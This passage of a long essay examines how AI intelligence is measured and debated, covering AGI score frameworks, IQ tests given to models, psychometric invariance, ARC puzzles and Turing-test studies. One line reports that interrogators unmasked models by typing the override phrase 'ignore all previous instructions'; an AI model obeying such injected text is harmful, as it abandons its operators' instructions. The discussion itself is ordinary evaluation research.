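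For most people, the arithmetic and geometric means are nearly equal. Someone who scores 80% in five domains and 90% in the other five has an arithmetic mean of 85% and a geometric mean of 84.9%. The two means differ more for models because models' scores are so uneven, and the more uneven the scores are, the less informative a single total is. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could reach 90% with no memory storage, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

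### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published at Google DeepMind in March 2026 gives no total. It also has ten parts, but draws on cognitive science and neuroscience more broadly. Eight of its faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

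Metacognition means knowing how well one's own thinking is going. A simple test would be to ask a model a hundred questions and have it rate its confidence in each answer. If it gives 80% every time, about eighty answers should be right. Executive functions include planning and resisting a tempting wrong response. Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as a full domain, but Burnell and colleagues want to measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

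The questions have to stay private so that no model can be trained on them. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, since a model may be unusually good or bad at multiple choice. Some tasks should be easy for people but hard for machines.

The broad sample of adults that the framework calls for then does the same tasks. A model's position in each faculty is the percentage of those people it outperforms. If it beats 930 out of 1,000 adults at reasoning and 40 out of 1,000 at learning, its profile shows the 93rd percentile in reasoning and the 4th in learning. This is easier to interpret than points out of ten because it compares the model directly with people. However, a percentile doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a model that narrowly beats everyone in the sample gets the same percentile as one that is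 far ahead of them.

Publishing a profile only partly avoids the aggregation problem. Burnell and colleagues explain what different profiles would mean with examples based on whether a system reaches a threshold, such as the human median or the 99th percentile, in all ten faculties. That amounts to judging the system by its lowest score, which is stricter than using either mean.

The two frameworks could also lead to different judgements of the same product. Suppose a company gives its model a notebook to record what each user says and consult the next day. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including built-in tools, and care how well it keeps track of information, whatever the mechanism, so they would probably count the notebook as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to treat it as another contortion. Burnell and colleagues admit that when a system searches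 the web for a historical date, their approach tests its ability to search rather than its memory for history.

The 2026 paper describes how to measure a model but reports no measurements of real ones, and the three profiles it shows are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that they are working with academics to build them. Without those tests, a model's profile would be largely blank for these four of the ten faculties.

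### IQ tests for adults

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is an IQ test that a psychologist gives to one person at a time. A person's score shows how they compare with a large sample of people the same age. The average is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024), in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, gave parts of the fourth edition to ten models and compared their scores with those of people aged 25 to 29. Two clinical psychologists marked the answers.

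The models of that time had very uneven scores. GPT-4o scored 150 on working memory and 141 on verbal comprehension, which includes defining words and explaining how a kite and an aeroplane are alike. But its score on perceptual reasoning, which covers visual patterns and puzzles, was 58, lower than 99.7% of people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest perceptual reasoning score of the six models that could take the visual tests, but that score was 81, compared with its 145 on verbal comprehension. Verbal and perceptual scores that far apart occurred in about 0.2% of the test's human sample.

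One visual test shows a picture with something important missing, such as a woman who casts no shadow beside a sign that does. All six models scored at about the lowest level the test can record. The researchers couldn't give any model an overall IQ because they had no fair way to run the processing-speed tests, which include copying symbols by hand within a time limit.

The working-memory scores need a caveat because at least one of the tests was easier for the models than for people. In that test, a psychologist reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it from memory. The models received the digits as text, which remained in their input while they answered. A person who could look at the digits while repeating them would do just as well. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion to text gave models an advantage on some tests. It also occasionally caused problems.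 When one model was told to listen, it replied that it was a text-based assistant and couldn't hear.

In a later study, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, wrote 428 new questions modelled on the Wechsler tests but ranging up to much harder ones. The digit strings run to 1,600 items, compared with nine at most in the original. The same algebra problems, about shapes that balance on scales, appear once in words and once in pictures. These are some of the results for three Google models:

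| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Reversing a string of digits | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Algebra in words | 61.5% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Algebra in pictures | 28.2% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 35.6% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models handle abstract reasoning better in words than in pictures, and that they have largely stopped improving at understanding visual scenes. That fits the models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro well, but it fits Gemini 3.1 Pro much less well, because that model got 38 of the 39 algebra problems right in both formats and was clearly better than its predecessors at finding missing details. It remains weak on visual patterns and missing details, where it still gets about one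 question in five wrong. The paper suggests a permanent architectural limit as an explanation, but the evidence for one looks weaker with each generation of models.

### Does the same score mean the same thing?

An IQ score is useful because it predicts other things about a person. People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold, so someone with an exceptional vocabulary is unlikely to score at the very bottom on visual puzzles. GPT-4o's results show that this inference can fail badly for a model. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model this way to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

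The property that a test needs here is measurement invariance. It holds when people or systems with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In symbols:

*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

*X* is the test score, *ξ* is the ability behind it, *y* is a particular level of that ability, *g* is a group, and *F* is the distribution of scores. The equation means that test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. An English vocabulary test fails this condition as a test of intelligence if one group grew up speaking English and the other didn't, because equally intelligent people from the two groups would get very different scores.

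Since nobody can observe ability directly, researchers usually assume a simple model of how each answer depends on it:

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

Here *α* is the average score at zero ability, *λ* is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and *ε* is random noise. Researchers estimate *α* and *λ* separately for each group. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, they reject invariance.

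For example, suppose that people's scores on a ten-point test follow their ability exactly, so *α* is 0 and *λ* is 1. Suppose also that models were trained on many similar questions, so for them *α* is 8 and *λ* is 0.1. Ignoring the noise, a score of 8.5 means an ability of 8.5 for a person but 5 for a model. Checking the test on more people would not reveal this difference, because the test measures people's ability correctly.

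Most of the direct evidence comes from personality and attitude questionnaires, and it counts against using human tests on models. A questionnaire might include both "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Scores on the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 in models, so the models that agreed more with one kind also agreed more with its opposite. Response habits of this sort accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

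Other studies report similar results. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work in which models' answers to a standard personality test did not fall into the five trait groups that people's answers form. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral attitudes. The scores didn't match how the models behaved on practical tasks, and some indicated the opposite behaviour.

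This evidence applies only partly to tests of ability. A habit of agreeing with everything can distort a personality score, but it can't produce 38 correct answers to 39 algebra problems. The digit test gives a more relevant reason for doubt, because people have to hold the digits in memory while a model still has them in its input. A model's score of 150 on that test shows that it handles digits well, but it is poor evidence of the wider ability the test measures in people.

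Requiring strict invariance may also be too demanding. *GYROval* notes that researchers who compare cultures disagree about whether it is necessary, and that one well-known index of human values fails the condition across countries. Some conclusions don't depend on it. If a model can't recall a grocery list from the day before, it has failed at something a user might want, whatever this implies about its general intelligence. Many of the tasks Hendrycks and colleagues use are informative in this direct way, even if the AGI score built from them is harder to interpret. Olawale Salaudeen of MIT co-wrote both that framework and the paper with the robot arm.

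Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI. The 428 questions from Galatzer-Levy and colleagues are a step in that direction, since they use an early Gemini model as the reference point. Gemini 3.1 Pro does far better on them than its predecessors. But the questions have no human norms, so we can't tell whether 80% on the visual patterns is above or below the average adult's score.

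## Do such scores show human-level cognition?

High scores in many subjects are better evidence of general intelligence than a high score in one. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* essay from February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at UC San Diego argue that there is now enough of this evidence to call current large language models AGI.

Philosophers and AI researchers replied within days. The critics disagree with the essay about whether it matters how a system arrives at its answers, how uneven its abilities can be, and which side has to prove its case.

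### The case for yes

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They look for breadth (ability in areas as different as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work) and depth (strong performance in each). They set no exact threshold, and judge systems by comparison with clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and calculators, which don't.

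Johnson lists four supposed requirements that a generally intelligent system doesn't have to meet. It doesn't have to be perfect, because experts make mistakes in their own fields, or master everything, because no person does. It doesn't have to work like a human brain, which is only one possible design, or exceed human ability, which would make it superintelligent. Many popular reasons for denying that models have reached a human level, such as that they invent facts or have never produced a new theory of physics, depend on one of these requirements.

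Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* similarly defended an earlier generation of models by comparing them with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was far slower, less reliable and harder to use than today's computers, but it was already a general-purpose machine.

Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, which a Turing test examines. In one such test in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The expert level requires gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest level requires revolutionary breakthroughs. They think frontier models have reached the first two levels but not the third. Most people never reach the expert level in even one field, so we credit people with general intelligence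 on much weaker evidence than models already provide.

The step from this evidence to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation. If a colleague follows a complicated argument, finds the mistake in it and explains the correction to someone else, the best explanation is that she understands the argument, and we can conclude this without scanning her brain. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the essay by the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes the essay's view that we infer intelligence in other people from "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving", and that the same method applies to machines. The evidence accumulates, though no single test is decisive.

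By this argument, someone who would call a stranger intelligent after reading her answers to fifty hard questions needs a reason not to say the same of a model that gave identical answers.

### Bodies, goals and slow learning

Some critics object that models lack things people have, such as a body. Chen and colleagues reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. Daniel Story, in a comment at Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent because Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but dismiss some of those tasks as anthropocentric when models can't do them.

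Story is right about the wording, but the essay could fix it by limiting its claim to tasks that a person can do through text, which would still cover most office work. Will Conner, another commenter, makes the more substantial objection that a body may matter because general intelligence needs feedback from its surroundings. Hawking is a weak counterexample, since he had two decades of ordinary physical life before he became ill. But a model can get feedback without a body, since it receives the results of its actions when it plays a video game or runs its own code.

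Models also don't form goals of their own. The essay compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers, argues that answering on request can't be enough for *general* intelligence. In a new and open-ended situation nobody has said what the task is, so an intelligent system has to decide what is worth doing. Another commenter replies that the lack of goals is probably a product choice, because companies want models to behave predictably.

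The Oracle seems to me the better guide to how people use the word "intelligent". An employee who solves every problem she is given but never takes the initiative is frustrating to work with, yet people would still call her intelligent.

The reply about learning is less convincing. Children learn a concept from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of data. Chen and colleagues respond that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game is as good as one who took a year. That is true of chess, but general intelligence is partly the ability to acquire new skills, and Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires them. By his definition, the player who took ten years is equally skilled but less intelligent, at least for chess.

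Comparing how much data models and people need is also complicated because a trained model can learn some things quickly. It can infer the rule of an ARC puzzle from three examples, about as many as a person needs. But the model normally doesn't retain the rule after the session ends, while a person may still remember it a week later.

A contributor to Leiter Reports complains that the essay excuses models from matching the best number theorist at number theory, because no human masters every field, but ignores the vast data, memory and energy that models have and humans don't. The contributor likens the comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. This complaint bears on how efficient a model's intelligence is, but it has less force against a claim about what the model can do. In the analogy, the projectile does travel through the air,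 and the dispute is over whether that counts as flight.

### Do many good scores add up to generality?

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the essay lowers the standard for AGI. The term originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known 2007 definition describes intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments. A fixed set of questions, however hard, covers little of that range.

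They add that benchmarks, including the Turing test, are often easy to game. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy, reportedly passed a version of the test long before modern language models by exploiting its judges' gullibility. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a medical study in which models still answered correctly when key inputs were missing, which suggests they weren't using those inputs. The models then became unstable when the researchers made small changes to the questions.

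ARC-AGI-3 gives their argument considerable support, at least for the models of early 2026. When the benchmark came out a month after the essay, the best model scored below 1%. Because the scoring penalizes wasted moves so heavily, a score near zero doesn't mean that a model understood nothing. But a system that could do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can should have scored higher.

By September, GPT-6 Astra was doing far better with either harness. Anyone who took the March results as proof that models can't handle novelty has to explain this improvement. Developers may have used the six months to train models on games of this kind, or the models may have become better at unfamiliar tasks. Testing them on a game unlike anything in ARC-AGI-3 would help to separate the two explanations, and ARC Prize's planned successor may provide such a game.

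The economic evidence in Quattrociocchi and colleagues is weaker. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and find this hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But productivity also depends on prices, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise. Johnson reports that the *Nature* essay treats profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not as part of what intelligence is. This seems right, since a brilliant person whom nobody employs adds very little to productivity.

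A related objection is that models can only interpolate, or fill gaps between examples they have seen, while people can also extrapolate beyond them. One commenter at Leiter Reports imagines a model that could write a Beatles song in the style of the composer Anton Webern, because its training data contained both, but could not have written the first "Eleanor Rigby". The distinction is clear for a single variable. If the data run from 0 to 10, 5 is inside the range and 15 is outside it.

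The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation becomes much less clear when each example has thousands of features. Another contributor to the same thread points out that almost any new input then lies outside the training data in some respect, so almost everything a model does with it counts as extrapolation. "They only interpolate" is therefore too vague to settle the question without some independent way to tell which answers are interpolations, though this doesn't show that models are creative.

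### Does it matter how a system gets its answers?

In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses an old example to show that intelligence can't consist of behaviour alone. Suppose someone filled an enormous table with a good reply to every possible conversation. A computer that merely looked up the right entry would converse perfectly, but it would not be intelligent.

The example works as a point about definitions, but no real system could be such a table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are

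10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

possible sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A language model is tiny by comparison, so it must work out most of its answers in some way instead of storing them all. Maudlin grants that the table is impossibly large. He thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system with good output can be much smaller, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

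Maudlin's other argument is better. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says the inference should use everything we know. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that a company had spent years making convincing imitation fruit and might have stocked the shelf. We know that a talking person has a human brain and grew up among other people, and that a language model has a very different history. We can therefore treat identical answers as strong evidence of intelligence in a person and weaker evidence in a model without being biased against machines.

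This answers the demand for consistency in principle, but it doesn't show how much weaker the evidence becomes. A shopper who suspects imitation fruit can cut it open or taste it. Someone testing a model can likewise give it new problems, change familiar ones, and examine how it reaches its answers. If the model kept passing such tests, its unusual origin would matter less and less.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, even when the pictures were new to them. This doesn't mean that the birds had a general ability to reason about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also report a comparison in which language models and human raters often gave news sources the same reliability rating. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, though, people tended to withhold judgement, while the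 models gave confident answers. Their agreement on easy cases therefore didn't show that the models would be cautious on hard ones.

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) goes further than Maudlin and rejects the inference itself. He holds that intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or science follows from that capacity but isn't the same thing. Feser thinks that defining intelligence by cognitive tasks repeats the mistake of a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and so "proves" that his pyrite is gold. He adds that the definition is circular if a "cognitive" task simply means one that requires intelligence.

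He also thinks nobody needs to weigh the evidence, just as nobody investigates whether the conjurers Penn and Teller perform real magic, because we already know that sleight of hand can produce only an illusion. On his account, computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so improving a model only improves the imitation.

The comparison with conjuring is weaker than it looks, because Penn and Teller know how their tricks work, whereas Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. Feser could reply that the details are irrelevant, since any program operates on form. But neurons also respond to electrical and chemical signals regardless of what they mean, and children learn language from sounds and other people's behaviour. Feser has to explain why brains can get from form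 to meaning and computers can't. He defends his view of the mind at length in his book *Immortal Souls*, but readers who reject that view have little reason to accept his conclusion about AI.

Chen and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Feser or Maudlin, but their essay addresses the related charge that language models lack an internal model of the world. They argue that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. On this view, a good answer to what would happen to a glass of water turned upside down in orbit is evidence of a world model. This argument again defines a mental ability by its results, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that approach.

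### Right answers for the wrong reason

How a model reaches an answer also matters in practice, because a method that works on one puzzle may fail on the next. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studied this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles similar to ARC's but simpler. Each puzzle is about one of 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule in words, and compared the models with people who had solved the puzzles online for an earlier study.

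In one puzzle, the top and bottom shapes disappear and the rest stay. Claude described the rule in much the same way as a human participant. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the code number of their colour, and delete the first two. This rule fitted all the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, where the answer is the colour in the middle, Claude used a similarly roundabout rule about rare colours and code numbers and happened to get the right answer.

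The models could use code numbers because the researchers gave them each grid as rows of digits, with a digit for each colour. The researchers also tried giving them pictures, which is how people saw the puzzles. These are the percentages of correct grids on a single attempt, with the models at a medium reasoning setting:

| | Digits | Pictures | Pictures, with programming tools |
|---|---|---|---|
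| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | Not tested | 73.0% | Not tested |

On the digits, o3 scored slightly above people. But Melanie Mitchell, who worked on the study, reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that when the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. If the 70% figure holds for o3, it solved fewer puzzles with the intended rule than people did, about 54% (0.771 × 0.7) compared with about 66% (0.73 × 0.9).

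Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, so the rules are reasonable evidence of the method, although a stated rule isn't always the one that produced the answer. A more serious problem is that people never saw the digits. Someone solving the puzzles from rows of numbers might also start sorting them, and would then look less "human" by this measure. Part of the gap between 70% and 90% may therefore come from the format rather than from any difference in how people and models think.

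The scores on pictures erred in the opposite direction. At about 5%, they made the models look much worse at abstract reasoning than they were. The models often stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, sometimes because they had misjudged its size.

All three models date from 2025. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 puzzles from the original ARC set. Besides solving each puzzle, the models had to use its rule in five other ways: write a program that carries it out, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The three newer models named here solved 84–89% of the puzzles in the usual way. Each of the five models in the study passed all five further tests on between 21% and 58% of the puzzles, which was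 25 to 52 percentage points below its ordinary score.

Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests has a 59% chance of passing all of them (0.9⁵). People's scores would fall too, and many people who find the puzzles easy couldn't write the program. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning settings, so the results probably understate what those models can do.

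The models' inconsistency is harder to explain away, because we would expect someone who understood a simple rule to apply it more consistently. The models often wrote a working program that stated a rule correctly, then contradicted the rule. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles in both. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five tests only 1–8% of the time.

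But nobody has measured how much steadier people are on these five tests. Beger and colleagues checked only that at least one of two or three team members could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) extends the earlier work to eight models with public parameters, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5, and deliberately excludes the big companies' proprietary models. So there is good evidence that some 2026 frontier models use rules unreliably, but the 70% versus 90% comparison still applies only to 2025 models.

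### Changing the alphabet

If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *pqrs* change to? Most people say *pqrt*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. *Response* (2023) then altered the problems, for example by moving the letter two places, to test whether GPT-3's ability was as general as it seemed.

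Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went further and changed the alphabet. Suppose *b* and *u* trade places, so that the alphabet begins *a, u, c, d* and later runs *r, s, t, b, v*. If *auc* changes to *aud*, then *rst* should change to *rsb*. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will say *rsu*. Other problems replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &.

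People did about as well with the strange alphabets as with the normal one. GPT-3 and the later GPT models that Lewis and Mitchell tested did substantially worse, and people scored higher on average than every model. We would expect this if the models had learned many facts about the familiar alphabet but had a weaker grasp of the idea of a next letter.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) proposes another explanation for such failures. Finding a letter's place in an unfamiliar alphabet requires counting, which language models of the time did badly. When GPT-4 could run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems at roughly the human level. On this account, the model understood the analogy but couldn't count well enough to finish the problem, much like the models that stated a ConceptARC rule correctly and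 then got the grid size wrong.

The counting explanation fits the letter problems well. It fits less well with Mitchell's finding that models were also less robust than people on most of the other analogies, including ones between short stories, where there is little to count. Both explanations concern models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tests with the frontier models of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro can reverse very long strings of digits without a mistake, so the altered alphabets would probably be much easier for a current model. It is harder to guess whether it would handle the altered stories as well as people do.

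### Is "human-level" the wrong scale?

Some writers think both sides are arguing over a badly chosen question. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities and says the answer to the *Nature* essay's question is yes in one sense and no in another. It traces the confusion to twentieth-century intelligence tests, which encouraged people to treat intelligence as one thing.

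If a model is better than a person at everything, it ranks above that person on any reasonable scale. If each is better at something, their order depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose a model scores 95 in mathematics and 20 in learning new tasks, while a person scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the model leads by 57.5 to 55. If learning counts twice as much as mathematics, the person leads by 57 to 45. The scores alone don't determine which weights to use.

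People's abilities are uneven too, but much less so, which is why a single IQ figure works better for them than for models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to psychologists' work on it. Even if they used that work, they would have to show that abilities correlate in models as they do in people, and GPT-5's very uneven scores on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that they may not.

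Chen and colleagues allow for uneven abilities, since they say that no one has to master everything. That would cover a historian who can't do calculus. But the historian could take a course, while a model that can't retain what it learned yesterday has trouble with every task that takes more than a day. Missing knowledge is easier to excuse than an inability to acquire it. However, David Duffy points out at Daily Nous that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which causes severe memory loss, are still generally intelligent. His example shows that a missing memory isn't automatically disqualifying, but people with the syndrome had normal memories while they were acquiring most of their abilities.

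A participant in the Leiter Reports thread would give up the category. The participant imagines that aliens arrive whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock, which is fun but involves no choices or strategy, and that we argue about whether this is a game. The word "game" worked well until the aliens came, and more argument about its meaning won't tell us anything new about rock-staring. Another participant describes language models as "uncanny partial agents", more powerful than people in some ways and less powerful in others.

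Some prominent AI researchers also disagree about the concept of general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, LeCun rejects it, while Hassabis defends it by distinguishing it from universal intelligence. In his view, a mind can be general without being able to do everything.

Many descriptions would be more accurate without the single scale. A hospital or a school would learn more from "better than most chemists at written chemistry questions, worse than most adults at remembering last week" than from "human-level". But the phrase is still useful where the gaps are small. If models catch up with people on memory, visual puzzles and the other abilities where they now lag, they will be at or above the human level however the abilities are weighted, and the objection to the scale will mostly no longer apply.

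### Who has to prove what?

The *Nature* essay asks sceptics to justify treating machines differently from people. Maudlin's point about imitation fruit shifts some of the burden of proof back to the essay, because a known difference in origin is a reason to ask for more evidence. A contributor to Leiter Reports thinks the essay must first establish what the intelligent thing is supposed to be, which might be GPT-5, one conversation with GPT-5, or the whole system of computers that runs it. This objection seems less damaging than Maudlin's, since a score can belong to a specified model under specified conditions, as it does on ARC-AGI-3.

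It is also much easier to show that a test is flawed than to show that a model lacks intelligence. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) holds that no machine will ever achieve AGI, but it says that audits of flawed benchmarks substantially weaken the evidence for general intelligence in current systems without providing any evidence that it is impossible. Similarly, if an exam paper had leaked, a student's mark of 95% would be weak evidence of what she knew, but it wouldn't show that she knew nothing.

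The burden of proof should therefore depend on the claim. Someone who says that a model can do almost all human cognitive tasks needs evidence from a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones and altered versions of familiar ones. That evidence was thin in February 2026. It has since become stronger for unfamiliar games but remains mixed for the flexible use of a rule. Someone who says that models can't reason abstractly at all has to account for the puzzles they solve with the intended rule. And if, as Feser holds, no behaviour could show that a computer is intelligent, then the case against machine intelligence has to rest on a theory of the mind, because a model's performance can't count for or against it.

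## What kind of expertise does the judgement require?

To show that a model can do almost all human cognitive tasks, somebody has to design a wide range of tests and interpret the results. People with very different training could claim this expertise. AI researchers know how the models work, psychologists have long experience of measuring minds, and specialists can tell whether an answer in their own subject is right. Philosophers study what words like "intelligence" mean. The best-known test of machine intelligence leaves the decision to members of the public rather than to any of these experts.

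### Ordinary people

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too vague to be worth discussing, with a game. An interrogator in a separate room from a man and a woman tries to work out from their typed answers which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version that later became standard, the interrogator questions a person and a machine that both claim to be human.

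Typing hides everyone's voice and appearance, and the interrogator can ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample conversation, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After 30 seconds, the reply is 105,621, which is 100 too low. An interrogator would recognize a machine that added instantly and perfectly.

Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an "average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In a 1952 BBC discussion, published as *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the single interrogator with a jury that excluded experts on machines. Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that he, like Chen and colleagues, wanted to judge machines by the everyday evidence we use to judge people. If he was right,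 anyone who can hold a conversation is qualified to judge.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the standard version with modern models. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* essay.) They recruited 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with another participant and a machine in side-by-side windows, and had five minutes to decide which was which. The median conversation was only eight messages long.

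All the language models received a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with some information about the game and recent news. In some rounds, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows about internet culture and uses slang. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent.

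| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 21% |

Because five minutes is short, the journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds an experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 instead. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17% of the time.

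An old objection to the Turing test is that its judges are easily misled, and the 73% figure partly supports it. Interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona picked the real person only 27% of the time, while random guessing would have been right half the time. They must have noticed some difference between the two witnesses and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, which can be wrong. For example, some people chose ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

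The interrogators also rarely tested the abilities in dispute. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model any better at physics or planning, which would be very odd if the test measured cognitive level. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead. Jones and Bergen argue that the models didn't win by easy tricks, since a model has to seem more human than a real person whom the interrogator is questioning at the same time. That is a fair defence of the result as a feat of imitation, but a model can seem more human than a stranger in a short chat without being able to do everything the stranger can.

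Better-informed members of the public might be harder to fool, although the evidence is mixed. An earlier study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting them. In the later experiments, knowledge of language models made no consistent difference, but the researchers didn't specifically recruit experts. The most accurate interrogators were those who typed nonsense or tried commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which other people could presumably learn to do.

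Ordinary people are better at judging a model's failures than its successes. Anyone can see that a model has forgotten yesterday's shopping list or booked a hotel in the wrong city, and most people have a good idea of what other adults can manage. They find it much harder to explain a success, because a right answer can have several causes.

### The horse that did arithmetic

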